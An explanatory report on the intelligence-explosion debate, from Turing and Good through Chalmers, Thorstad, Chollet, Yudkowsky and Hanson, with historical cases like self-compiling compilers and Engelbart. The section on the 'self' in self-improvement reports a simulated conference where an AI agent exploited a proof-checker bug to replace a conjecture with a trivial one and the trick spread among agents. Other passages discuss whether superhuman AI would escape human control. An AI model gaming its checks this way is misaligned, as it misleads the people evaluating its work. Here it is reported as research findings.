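# Would AI systems that make new tools and share what they learn be a qualitative break from earlier computing? The evidence and the singularity debate

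## The claim, and what would count as a qualitative break

Computers have grown faster and cheaper since the 1940s, and for most of that time some mathematicians and engineers have expected them eventually to gain general intelligence, the ability to do many kinds of intellectual work, including unfamiliar ones, without anyone rebuilding them for each. Proponents argue that such machines would differ in kind from earlier computers because they could design better tools, including better machines, and immediately share whatever any of them learned. Some writers expect this to lead to an abrupt transition, which they call a singularity. Others think that computers will continue to do particular jobs that people give them, or that any self-improvement would soon slow down.

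### Two abilities

The claim combines two abilities that are easy to confuse: making tools that make better tools, and using a network to share what is learned.

A tool here is anything that helps to get work done, which in computing mostly means programs, algorithms, chips and AI models. People have long used tools to make better tools; a lathe, for example, can cut the screws for a better lathe. A machine that also did the designing, and produced a better designer, would be new. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the end point as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this recursive self-improvement, and says that it has not reached this point and that the outcome is not inevitable. This report uses the term more broadly for any process in which AI systems help to build better AI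 systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without people involved. In this broader sense, the process can begin long before AI systems can do the work alone.

What an AI model has learned is stored in a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy, whereas surgeons have to learn a colleague's better stitch by watching and practising. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks this ease of copying gives digital systems a great advantage over brains. AI systems can also share results in writing. In one project at Anthropic, several systems worked on the same research problem in parallel and sent each other their findings. An ordinary software update can reach a million phones overnight, but it carries what programmers worked out rather than anything the phones learned.

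An AI system could have either ability without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A fleet of delivery robots could pool what they learn about kerbs and doorsteps without ever designing a robot, and a single system could design its successor with no other systems to share with. The two abilities would probably reinforce each other, though, because if one copy found a better way to lay out a chip and thousands of copies had it the same day, they could all use it in the next round of design.

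### General hardware, particular programs

The opposing view is that computers are task-specific, meaning that each system does only the kind of work that people programmed or trained it for. This view dates back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Alan Turing quoted this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and guessed that people held such opinions because they generalized from the machines they had seen, each of which served one narrow purpose and was useless for a slightly different one.

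Whether they were right depends on what one means by a computer. If it means the hardware, Turing (1936) removed the limitation in theory. The paper describes simple machines that read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move left, move right or stay put, and which state to enter next. Each table computes only one sequence of digits. Turing then wrote the table as a string of symbols and put it on the tape of another machine, the universal machine. This machine notes the current state and symbol of the machine it is imitating, finds the rule that applies, writes down the resulting configuration, and repeats. It therefore prints whatever the original would have printed. Since any table can go on the tape, one machine of fixed design can do the work of all the others.

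The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* points out that harder tasks need only more storage, not more complicated machines. This is more surprising than it now seems. The timeline in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* dates the first working electronic computer with a stored program to 21 June 1948, in Manchester, twelve years after Turing's 1936 paper.

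In 1950 Turing pointed out that, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new process, because a single digital computer can do them all, "suitably programmed for each case". People still had to write a separate program for each task, such as payroll or chess. Turing estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might produce a program that could pass for a human in typed conversation, provided that they discarded nothing. He thought a quicker method desirable, and proposed writing a simple program, like the mind of a child, and then teaching it.

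Modern computers have always had general-purpose hardware. The two sides disagree about who has to produce the software and how much of their work each new task requires.

### Programs, models and agents

Turing's quicker method resembles what developers do now, and following it requires a few terms. A traditional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. For example, a phone's timer counts down and rings at zero because a programmer spelled out those steps.

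To make a photo app that can find pictures of dogs, engineers write a training procedure and run it on many examples to produce a trained model, rather than spelling out the steps for recognizing a dog. Most current models are neural networks, and the numbers in a network that hold what it has learned are called weights. When someone downloads a language for offline use in a translation app, much of the download may be weights. As the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), researchers often describe such systems as grown rather than built. A mathematical procedure adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the result seems to work, and engineers don't have the part-by-part understanding of it that they have of a smartphone.

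Training changes a model's weights, but ordinary use does not. Someone who mentions a nut allergy to a chatbot will get recipes without nuts for the rest of the conversation only because the allergy is in the text the model is processing. Some products keep notes and feed them into later conversations. Toner judged in May 2025 that developers still had no good method between retraining a model and giving it more text, one that would let a system get steadily better at a job over six months as an employee might. This matters for the sharing half of the claim because machines can immediately share only what they have already learned. If they learn mainly in large, occasional rounds of training, they have less to share from day to day than the claim suggests.

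An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. Today, agents are usually built around a trained model. An agent asked to arrange a trip, for example, looks up the trains, compares fares, fills in the booking form and tries another route if the first has sold out.

*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that models such as GPT turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology that people configure for specific uses. If so, trained models might end task-specificity in software, roughly as the universal machine did in hardware. A sceptic can reply that people still configure the models and choose the job.

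At this point the dispute often shifts to control. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep in control of. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) responds that their essay underrates how different superintelligent AI may be. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had gone further in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), claiming that a machine that far surpassed people would be no more their tool than people are the tools of rabbits. But a system can be general and still be a tool that people use when they choose. Control matters to the question of a qualitative break mainly in a narrower sense, namely whether the work has to stop and wait for a person.

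### What people mean by "singularity"

The word has at least four meanings, and they call for different evidence.

The oldest version of the singularity claim concerns accelerating change. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of a fellow mathematician who had died the year before, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was changing human life ever faster. This acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, which does not mention thinking machines. Vinge noticed the omission and took von Neumann to mean ordinary progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil belongs largely to the same tradition. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated long-run technological trends to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by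 2045.

Vinge used "singularity" for a limit to prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and we would struggle to predict what they would do. Vinge thought computers were only one possible cause. Networks might "wake up", people might merge with their machines, or biologists might improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

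In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating growth in machine ability. He reasoned that designing machines itself takes intelligence. Because this claim describes a mechanism, its parts can be checked separately, unlike a claim about a limit to prediction.

In mathematics, the kind of singularity relevant here is a point where a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. For example, 1/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years, equals 1 at year 9, 10 at year 9.9 and 100 at year 9.99, and has no value at year 10. A quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is finite on every date, so Vinge's phrase "exponential runaway" describes a curve that has no singularity in this sense. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a formula like 1/(10 − *t*) at most indicates a date by which the formula must have stopped being true.

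These meanings are hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil's method extends trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, which Vinge thought nobody could do. The confusion persists. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both say the singularity has begun, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says we are in its foothills, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers to speak of "the AI exponential". The article defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. Any measurable help from AI in building AI would meet that definition, so it is much less demanding than Vinge's. From here on, "singularity" without qualification means a transition after which change is too fast or too strange to foresee.

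### Four marks of a break

A qualitative break here means a change in how computing progresses, not only in how much it can do. There is no agreed test for one, so this report uses its own four criteria, chosen so that evidence could count for or against each: generality, closure, acceleration and lasting effect outside computing.

Generality means that a system takes on new kinds of work without new human programming. A phone does hundreds of things, but that breadth alone doesn't make it general, because programmers had to work on each one. If a firm needs six engineers and three months to fit a model to its insurance claims, the model shows generality only weakly.

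Closure means that people are not the limiting step in the loop of improvement, though they may still be involved. Suppose that one round of improvement takes ten days, nine for building and one for human review. If machines did the building instantly, the generation time, or the time each round takes, would fall to one day. Only faster review could then shorten it further. Anthropic foresees this problem if its models write code faster than its staff can read it. Toner lists other possible limiting steps, including poor judgement about which experiments are worth running and experiments that need the physical world. Physical experiments could hold back even a loop with no people in it. As of August 2026, according to Axios, people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

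Acceleration is harder to define, because computing has grown by repeated doubling for decades, and a quantity that doubles every two years adds more each year than the year before. If that counted as acceleration, the break would have come long ago. This criterion therefore requires the proportional rate of progress to rise, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

A closed loop need not accelerate. Turing compared ideas to neutrons entering an atomic pile, where the disturbance dies away if the pile is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. If an AI system improves itself unattended by 10% in the first round, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on, it can run forever without becoming more than about 21% better than when it started. Progress can also accelerate without a closed loop. If companies triple their spending on researchers and chips, progress may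 well speed up while people still make every design decision.

The remaining mark is a lasting effect outside computing, whether on science, the economy or daily life. Plenty of ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, has had this kind of effect without any loop of self-improvement. Vinge described a future with this mark but no singularity, in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and performance levels off. People would have very powerful machines that they could not improve further. Vinge expected this future to look like a golden age, and also to be an end of progress.

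Conversely, an intelligence explosion could be under way inside a few laboratories while little changed elsewhere, because, as Axios notes, companies would still have to reorganise their work and governments to acquire expertise. That would fit Good's meaning of the word before Vinge's.

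## The argument that machines designing machines would lead to an intelligence explosion

Good, who had worked alongside Turing, published the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Much of the paper offers a theory of how the brain works. The argument itself takes up three sentences, which contain five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
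2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

The fourth step, which Good called unquestionable, does not follow from the first three alone. If "even better machines" means better than any that people could design, step 3 is true by definition. But an explosion also requires that the machine design one better than itself, that its successors do the same, and that the gains not dwindle. Good also moved from what such a machine could do to what would happen, as though nothing might prevent it. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

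### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument so that anyone who rejects it can see which premise they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. It follows that there will be AI++.

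Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three hold only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a ban or reluctance. These timescales are long enough that the conclusion could come true without a singularity in the sense of change too fast to foresee. For example, AI+ could arrive thirty years after AI, and AI++ thirty years after that.

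Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half. Few of the critics below rely on denying this premise.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Their method must be what Chalmers calls extendible, meaning that they can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Copying a brain neuron by neuron into a computer has a similar limitation, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because people can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

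Developers did take the machine-learning route, and it has proved very extendible so far. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, estimates that cheaper computation (1.5 times a year), higher spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times) together increase the effective computing power behind AI about tenfold every year. The report also describes a possible ceiling, the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be unable to form concepts that people have not already formed. Even a model trained on vast amounts of pre-Newtonian science would probably not arrive at general relativity.

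AI systems have recently found faster algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) than any people had found, though people posed the problem using existing concepts. Genewein and colleagues add that even if each system did stop near the human level, a great many fast copies working together might surpass it.

The third premise plays the same role as Good's fourth step, and Chalmers supports it by induction. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀. If every machine in the line can build a successor that improves on it by at least as much as AI₁ improved on AI₀, the line eventually reaches AI++. To justify assuming this of every machine, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

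The argument depends heavily on this thesis. Suppose that AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and that, starting from human level, each machine builds one 10% better than itself. The forty-ninth generation would pass the hundredfold mark. If each gain is instead half the one before, as in the earlier example of a loop that fades, the machines never get more than about 21% above human level. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so someone who had seen only the first generation could not tell them apart.

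The thesis also leaves the timing open. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, but almost a century at one every two years. Chalmers expects the pace to pick up because the machines doing the designing would run on ever faster hardware. He treats this "speed explosion" as logically separate from the intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or cleverer without getting faster.

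Chalmers identified the proportionality thesis as the most crucial assumption and perhaps the most promising one to attack, but few people did. When he replied to 26 commentaries on the paper in 2012, he was mildly disappointed that none had focused on it.

### Whether the gains would keep coming

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. Thorstad disputes only the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow.

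Thorstad starts with Chalmers's evidence, which is thin. Chalmers observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case, and a favorable one, because the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. He also objects that the example conflates intelligence with a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right to the extent that the example supports one large step, whereas the induction needs dozens.

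Thorstad's positive case begins with the tendency for ideas to become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 sustaining that pace took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the problems are difficult whoever does the research.

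Genewein and colleagues accept that research gets harder but doubt that this would matter much for AI research. The semiconductor industry took decades to increase its number of researchers eighteenfold. A company with capable artificial researchers could run twenty times as many within hours by diverting computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. They acknowledge that this would speed up only the thinking, since the extra researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

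The chip figures also damage Chalmers's argument less than they first appear to. Between 1971 and 2014, capacity doubled about twenty-one times while research effort doubled only about four times. If the chips themselves had supplied the effort, in proportion to their capacity, those returns would have been more than enough to sustain an explosion in capacity. Returns can therefore diminish severely without stopping the loop. The mathematical models address how severely they can diminish before it stops.

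Thorstad can reply that capacity is not intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He raises the same objection to Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known later case for an explosion. Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that effort had risen steeply and that the doubling had been in hardware.

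Thorstad also holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By that standard, Bostrom's version of the claim needs much stronger evidence than Chalmers's. Bostrom thought the transition to superintelligence would probably take anything from minutes to a few years, and in one of his models intelligence grows a thousandfold in under eighteen months. Chalmers allows for the process to take decades.

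### Chess and the choice of scale

Chess is a well-known example of large increases in resources producing only modest increases in ability. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed it in January 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He looked at the strength of chess programs since the 1980s in Elo points, the standard measure of playing skill. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially over that time, but the ratings had risen almost linearly. Felten argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence will grow barely faster than linearly and there will be no explosion. Thorstad cites a study that found the same pattern in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs.

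However, the line is straight partly because of how the Elo scale works. A player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, so a lead of 1,000 points means odds of more than 300 to 1. A program that gains points at a steady rate is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Chalmers had already noted that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

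Chess is also limited evidence because a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs. Felten's graph shows how much skill people got for the computing power and algorithms they put in, which is one step in the loop that Good described. It doesn't show the other step, how a system's skill affects the quality of what it designs next.

Felten said that nobody can know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, though he found similar diminishing returns very plausible. He concluded that Good was not entitled to say "unquestionably" and that the burden of proof lies with those who expect an explosion. The chess record is enough to establish the first conclusion, because a single coherent alternative shows that an explosion is open to question.

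### One machine or a whole civilization

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher who later designed tests of generality, objected to the idea of a mind that improves in isolation. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage that year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He had debated related questions with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

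Chollet denied that there is any such thing as general intelligence. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method can outperform random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes those of universes with no order, and ours has a lot of order. For example, someone might have to predict the tosses of a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives about 67%. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it does almost as well as the first rule on the 73% coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. A person is more general still, because they would notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails.

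This seems enough to answer the theorem. In any case, Chalmers had already shown how to restate the argument without general intelligence. It requires only that we can build systems with more of some ability *G* than we have, and that increases in a builder's *G* bring at least proportionate increases in the *G* of the best system it can build. Programming ability is a candidate. If our first creation has δ times our level of *G*, with δ greater than 1, the *n*th generation can have at least δⁿ times our level.

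Chollet argued mainly that our ability to solve problems comes largely from civilization, with its books, tools and institutions. A clever human raised in the jungle, he wrote, is "but a hairless ape", and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. In his view, civilization as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that AI will be no more able to build a better one by itself than any of us is. This exposes a gap in Good's definition, which compares the machine with "any man". A machine could outdo every engineer individually and still fall short of the thousands of engineers, and the decades of accumulated tools, that produced it.

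Yudkowsky answered that humans are a poor guide to what is possible because they all have nearly the same brain. No individual could reinvent the accumulated skill of Go players and then beat the best of them, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. People also combine their abilities inefficiently. Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against thousands of opponents who coordinated online. Good (1962) had made a related point, which bears on the claim about AI systems sharing what they learn. He argued that machines could communicate so well that they acted as a single machine, whereas human committees depend on "the slow medium of speech".

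Go is a favourable example for Yudkowsky because its rules never change and a program can play itself millions of times, with a clear result as soon as each game ends. Nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to score a design for a better AI system. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and the wider problems that people solve, but accepted that someone might find one. He also said that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the full case for an intelligence explosion.

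They also disagreed about what feedback loops do in practice. Chollet held that most systems, including science, already improve themselves in some sense, and that they make linear progress because something else always becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky pointed to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially rather than being stopped by a bottleneck such as the wheat supply in the year 1200. His example refutes the claim that such systems cannot grow exponentially. But steady exponential growth is not acceleration as defined earlier, and the world economy is a feedback loop that runs through all of civilization, which is the kind Chollet believed in.

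Thorstad makes the bottleneck objection more precise. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole can never go more than ten times faster. For example, a ten-day round that includes a day of human review will always take at least a day. He expects the slow parts to include mining, building factories and generating power. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, with no new physical experiments, progress might be only 50 times faster. That guess allows for large bottlenecks, but a field that did fifty years of work in one would still look explosive to outsiders.

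Physical limits guarantee that growth in machine intelligence will stop eventually, but it could stop a little above the human level or far above it. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that rapid growth tends to level off. A famous 1960 model, for example, implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Chalmers agrees that physics imposes limits but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near them.

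### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Good's and Chalmers's arguments do not logically require one, since in them each machine designs another machine. Genewein and colleagues say they use the word in a purely structural sense, for a process that feeds back into itself, and that "auto-improvement" would do as well. But Salvaggio's concern is the practical difficulty that someone has to draw a boundary around the system that is supposed to be improving, and something has to indicate when a change is an improvement.

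In programming and mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, and training against such checks has made models much better at both. Salvaggio doubts that this carries over to the rest of research. Agents that are copies of one model have all had the same training, so a closed group of them may keep repeating the same ideas without making progress. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the research questions from people's unpublished submissions to a machine-learning conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the experimental set-up, but they persisted with approaches that had obviously failed.

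That result concerns the models of 2026 and could soon be out of date, but the underlying point is harder to dismiss. A machine that builds successors must be able to tell which of them are better, a requirement that neither Good nor Chalmers stated. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and regard it as one of the most plausible practical barriers. They describe a simulated conference at which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, but the trick spread quickly through the group, which suggests that fast sharing can spread mistakes and cheats as well as discoveries.

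Salvaggio's question about boundaries also has more than one reasonable answer. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve AI and compare them with genetic, cultural and cooperative evolution.

In the genetic route, AI systems write better code and designs for the next generation, such as training programs, network architectures or chip layouts. Good described this route, which was never open to people in the same way because they could not edit their own genes.

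In the cultural route, a system uses computing power to work something out and saves the result as data, such as a proof, a program or a worked solution. Later systems can look it up or train on it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, improved in this way while its design stayed fixed. Its neural network suggested moves, a search through possible continuations found better ones, and training on the results improved the network for later searches.

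The cooperative route depends on the division of labour. Agents that specialize can do the same work with fewer resources, and the group can use the resources it saves to add more agents, which can specialize further. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food. They add that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and that the agents' specialization is often superficial.

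On the cultural and cooperative routes, AI systems improve partly by sharing what they learn, and no single machine has to design one better than itself. That weakens Chollet's objection considerably, since a population of AI systems with its own records and division of labour would be rather like a civilization. A bottleneck on one route also need not block the others. For example, waiting for factories to make new chips would not stop AI systems from using stored proofs. Genewein and colleagues still do not predict an explosion. They say that AI capabilities could explode, taper out fairly quickly or do anything in between, and that there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast.

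### What argument can settle

Argument is enough to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. Chalmers's conclusion follows from his premises. The existence of physical limits does not refute it, because forty-nine generations of 10% improvement involve no infinite quantities.

Chalmers argues that an explosion would require self-amplification, correlation and manifestation. For self-amplification, the proportionality thesis, or something close enough to it, must hold for enough generations. The evaluation problem also bears on this requirement. Correlation means that growth in one ability must also improve other abilities people care about. Without it, programming skill might explode while skill at curing diseases or keeping the peace lagged far behind. Felten observed that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold in a few decades without making anyone ten billion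 times happier. A change with no lasting effect outside computing would lack one of the four marks of a qualitative break.

Manifestation means that somebody uses the capacity. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since either people or the machines themselves might choose not to go ahead. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI system has less straightforward incentives to improve itself than the classic accounts assume. For now this matters less than it might, because AI companies decide whether to build the next model and have strong commercial reasons to do so.

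Argument alone cannot establish the size of the returns, because the concept of intelligence doesn't determine whether a 10% better designer produces a successor that is better by another 5%, 10% or 20%. The answer may also differ between chips, algorithms and data, and change as each matures.

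## Earlier tools that improved tools: compilers, Engelbart and EURISKO

Argument leaves open how much a better designer would improve the next one, but people have been running loops of a similar kind for a long time, and the results are on record. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the 2008 blog posts in which they argued about what those results imply for AI. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion in ability.)

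Robin Hanson's opening post, "Fund UberTool?", defines one type of tool as aiding another if people use the first to improve the second. Aiding can run in a cycle. For example, engineers use a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for a machine, to build their chip-design software. They use that software to lay out a faster processor, and the compiler's maintainers then write and test its next version on computers with the new processor.

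Hanson expected tools to improve fastest where the cycle is short and each tool helps the next one a lot. He called a burst of such mutual improvement a "storm" and thought that storms usually run out quickly. He imagined a company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist to fund one. UberTool would keep its best improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to let it dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he asked why anyone should believe the same story about a small team of AI systems.

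### Compilers

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote instructions in the numerical code of a particular machine, or in something close to it. By 1952, Grace Hopper's group at Remington Rand had a program that fetched ready-made routines and combined them. In 1957, IBM released a compiler for FORTRAN, a language that resembles algebra. People called this kind of work "automatic programming", a reasonable name when translating formulas into machine instructions took up much of a programmer's day. Once compilers did the translating, "programming" came to mean the remaining work of deciding what a program should do and describing it exactly. Compilers gave little help with that, although language models now do some of it. Programmers got much more done and took on bigger programs, but people still had to invent each new language and each better compiler.

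The shortest cycle of tools improving tools is a tool that improves itself. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp. They ran the compiler on an interpreter, a slower program that carries out Lisp instructions without translating them, and had the compiler translate its own source code. This produced the same compiler in fast machine code. Many later compilers have also compiled themselves.

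Yudkowsky used an optimising compiler, which makes programs faster as it translates them, to explain why this cycle doesn't keep accelerating. Suppose the compiler makes programs 20% faster and somebody runs it on its own source code. The new compiler runs 20% faster, but it makes exactly the same optimisations as the old one, because an optimising compiler must not change what a program does. Compiling the source code again with the new compiler produces an identical file, so the gain stops at 20%.

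Yudkowsky then considered a possible exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until it runs out of time. A faster version would find more. If the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, the second version is 20% × 1.2 = 24% faster than the original, and the third is 20% × 1.24 = 24.8% faster. The series approaches 25%, the solution of *s* = 0.2(1 + *s*). More generally, a first gain of *g* leads to a final gain of *g*/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 100%. A compiler that gained 50% on its first pass would end up twice as fast as it began, and one that gained 100% or more would never stop improving.

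The numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic. The gains die away because a faster compiler is no better at finding new kinds of optimisation. As in the earlier example of a closed loop that fades, this happens even though nobody has to do anything between passes.

### Chip-design software

Engineers drew the circuits of Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, by hand. It had 2,300 transistors. Over the next two decades, engineers came to rely on software to simulate circuits, position the parts and route the wires. Later programs could turn a written description of what a circuit should do into a network of logic gates. No team could place the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand, so engineers now need the previous generation of processors to design the next.

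Chip capacity kept doubling steadily for more than four decades, though this took increasing research effort, as described earlier. The doubling time didn't shorten, so the loop between chips and design software didn't accelerate. Perhaps the software contributed little compared with better manufacturing, or perhaps it contributed a great deal and the growing difficulty of the work cancelled it out. We can't tell which from the trend, because there was no chip industry without the software to compare it with.

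In 2008, Yudkowsky accepted that some of the ways computers help improve computers "verge on being repeatable". He also observed that no company or country had managed to turn a lead in computing into a compounding one, partly because everyone depends on suppliers. A firm with wonderful software tools still buys its processors and electricity from other companies, and its tools don't improve those products.

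### Engelbart's plan

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out to create a loop of this kind, in which his team would use its own tools to develop better ones. His 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. In a passage that Nielsen (2015) quotes, Engelbart rejected "isolated clever tricks" in favour of "a way of life in an integrated domain", where hunches and trial and error would coexist with powerful concepts and electronic aids.

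In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included a mouse, hypertext (text with links), video conferencing and email, years before most people had any of these. Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer than anyone else to carrying out the UberTool plan, though he noted that Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. But Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had apparently not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

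Hanson doubted that Engelbart's problem was a lack of vision, or that seeing modern software on a trip forward in time would have helped him much. In his view, most tools need a few key insights and then thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use the tools. A small team can't supply all these insights, however good its ideas.

In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky argued that the human brain was the most important part of Engelbart's loop and that nothing the team built improved it. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because the hard part is coming up with good sentences and arguments. Yudkowsky wrote that things might have been different if each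 mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

He pictured the causes of human achievement as a series of levels. Evolution shaped the brain, whose workings we can't observe directly. The brain uses methods such as science to acquire knowledge, which it applies to particular problems. A change at an early level affects all the later ones, whereas the computer mouse comes in near the end. Hanson asked why only changes to the brain should count as recursive. Many inventions have widened the range of things people can deliberately improve, and each addition helps with the others.

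Hanson also asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant and that it mattered how much of the gain went into making better tools, which would then help make even better ones. Even that gain would be small for one isolated team. If a team produces 1% of the progress it relies on, making the team 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to the total.

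Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that progress in computing depended on many people outside Engelbart's laboratory, but they disagreed about whether the same would be true of AI. Hanson saw no reason why AI systems wouldn't need thousands of small contributions too, and in a later post, "Shared AI Wins", he expected them to pool their improvements. Yudkowsky thought that a machine might do more and more of the outside world's intellectual work itself. Engelbart's case can't show who was right, because his tools never did that kind of work. The case is also hard to interpret because his funding ran out.

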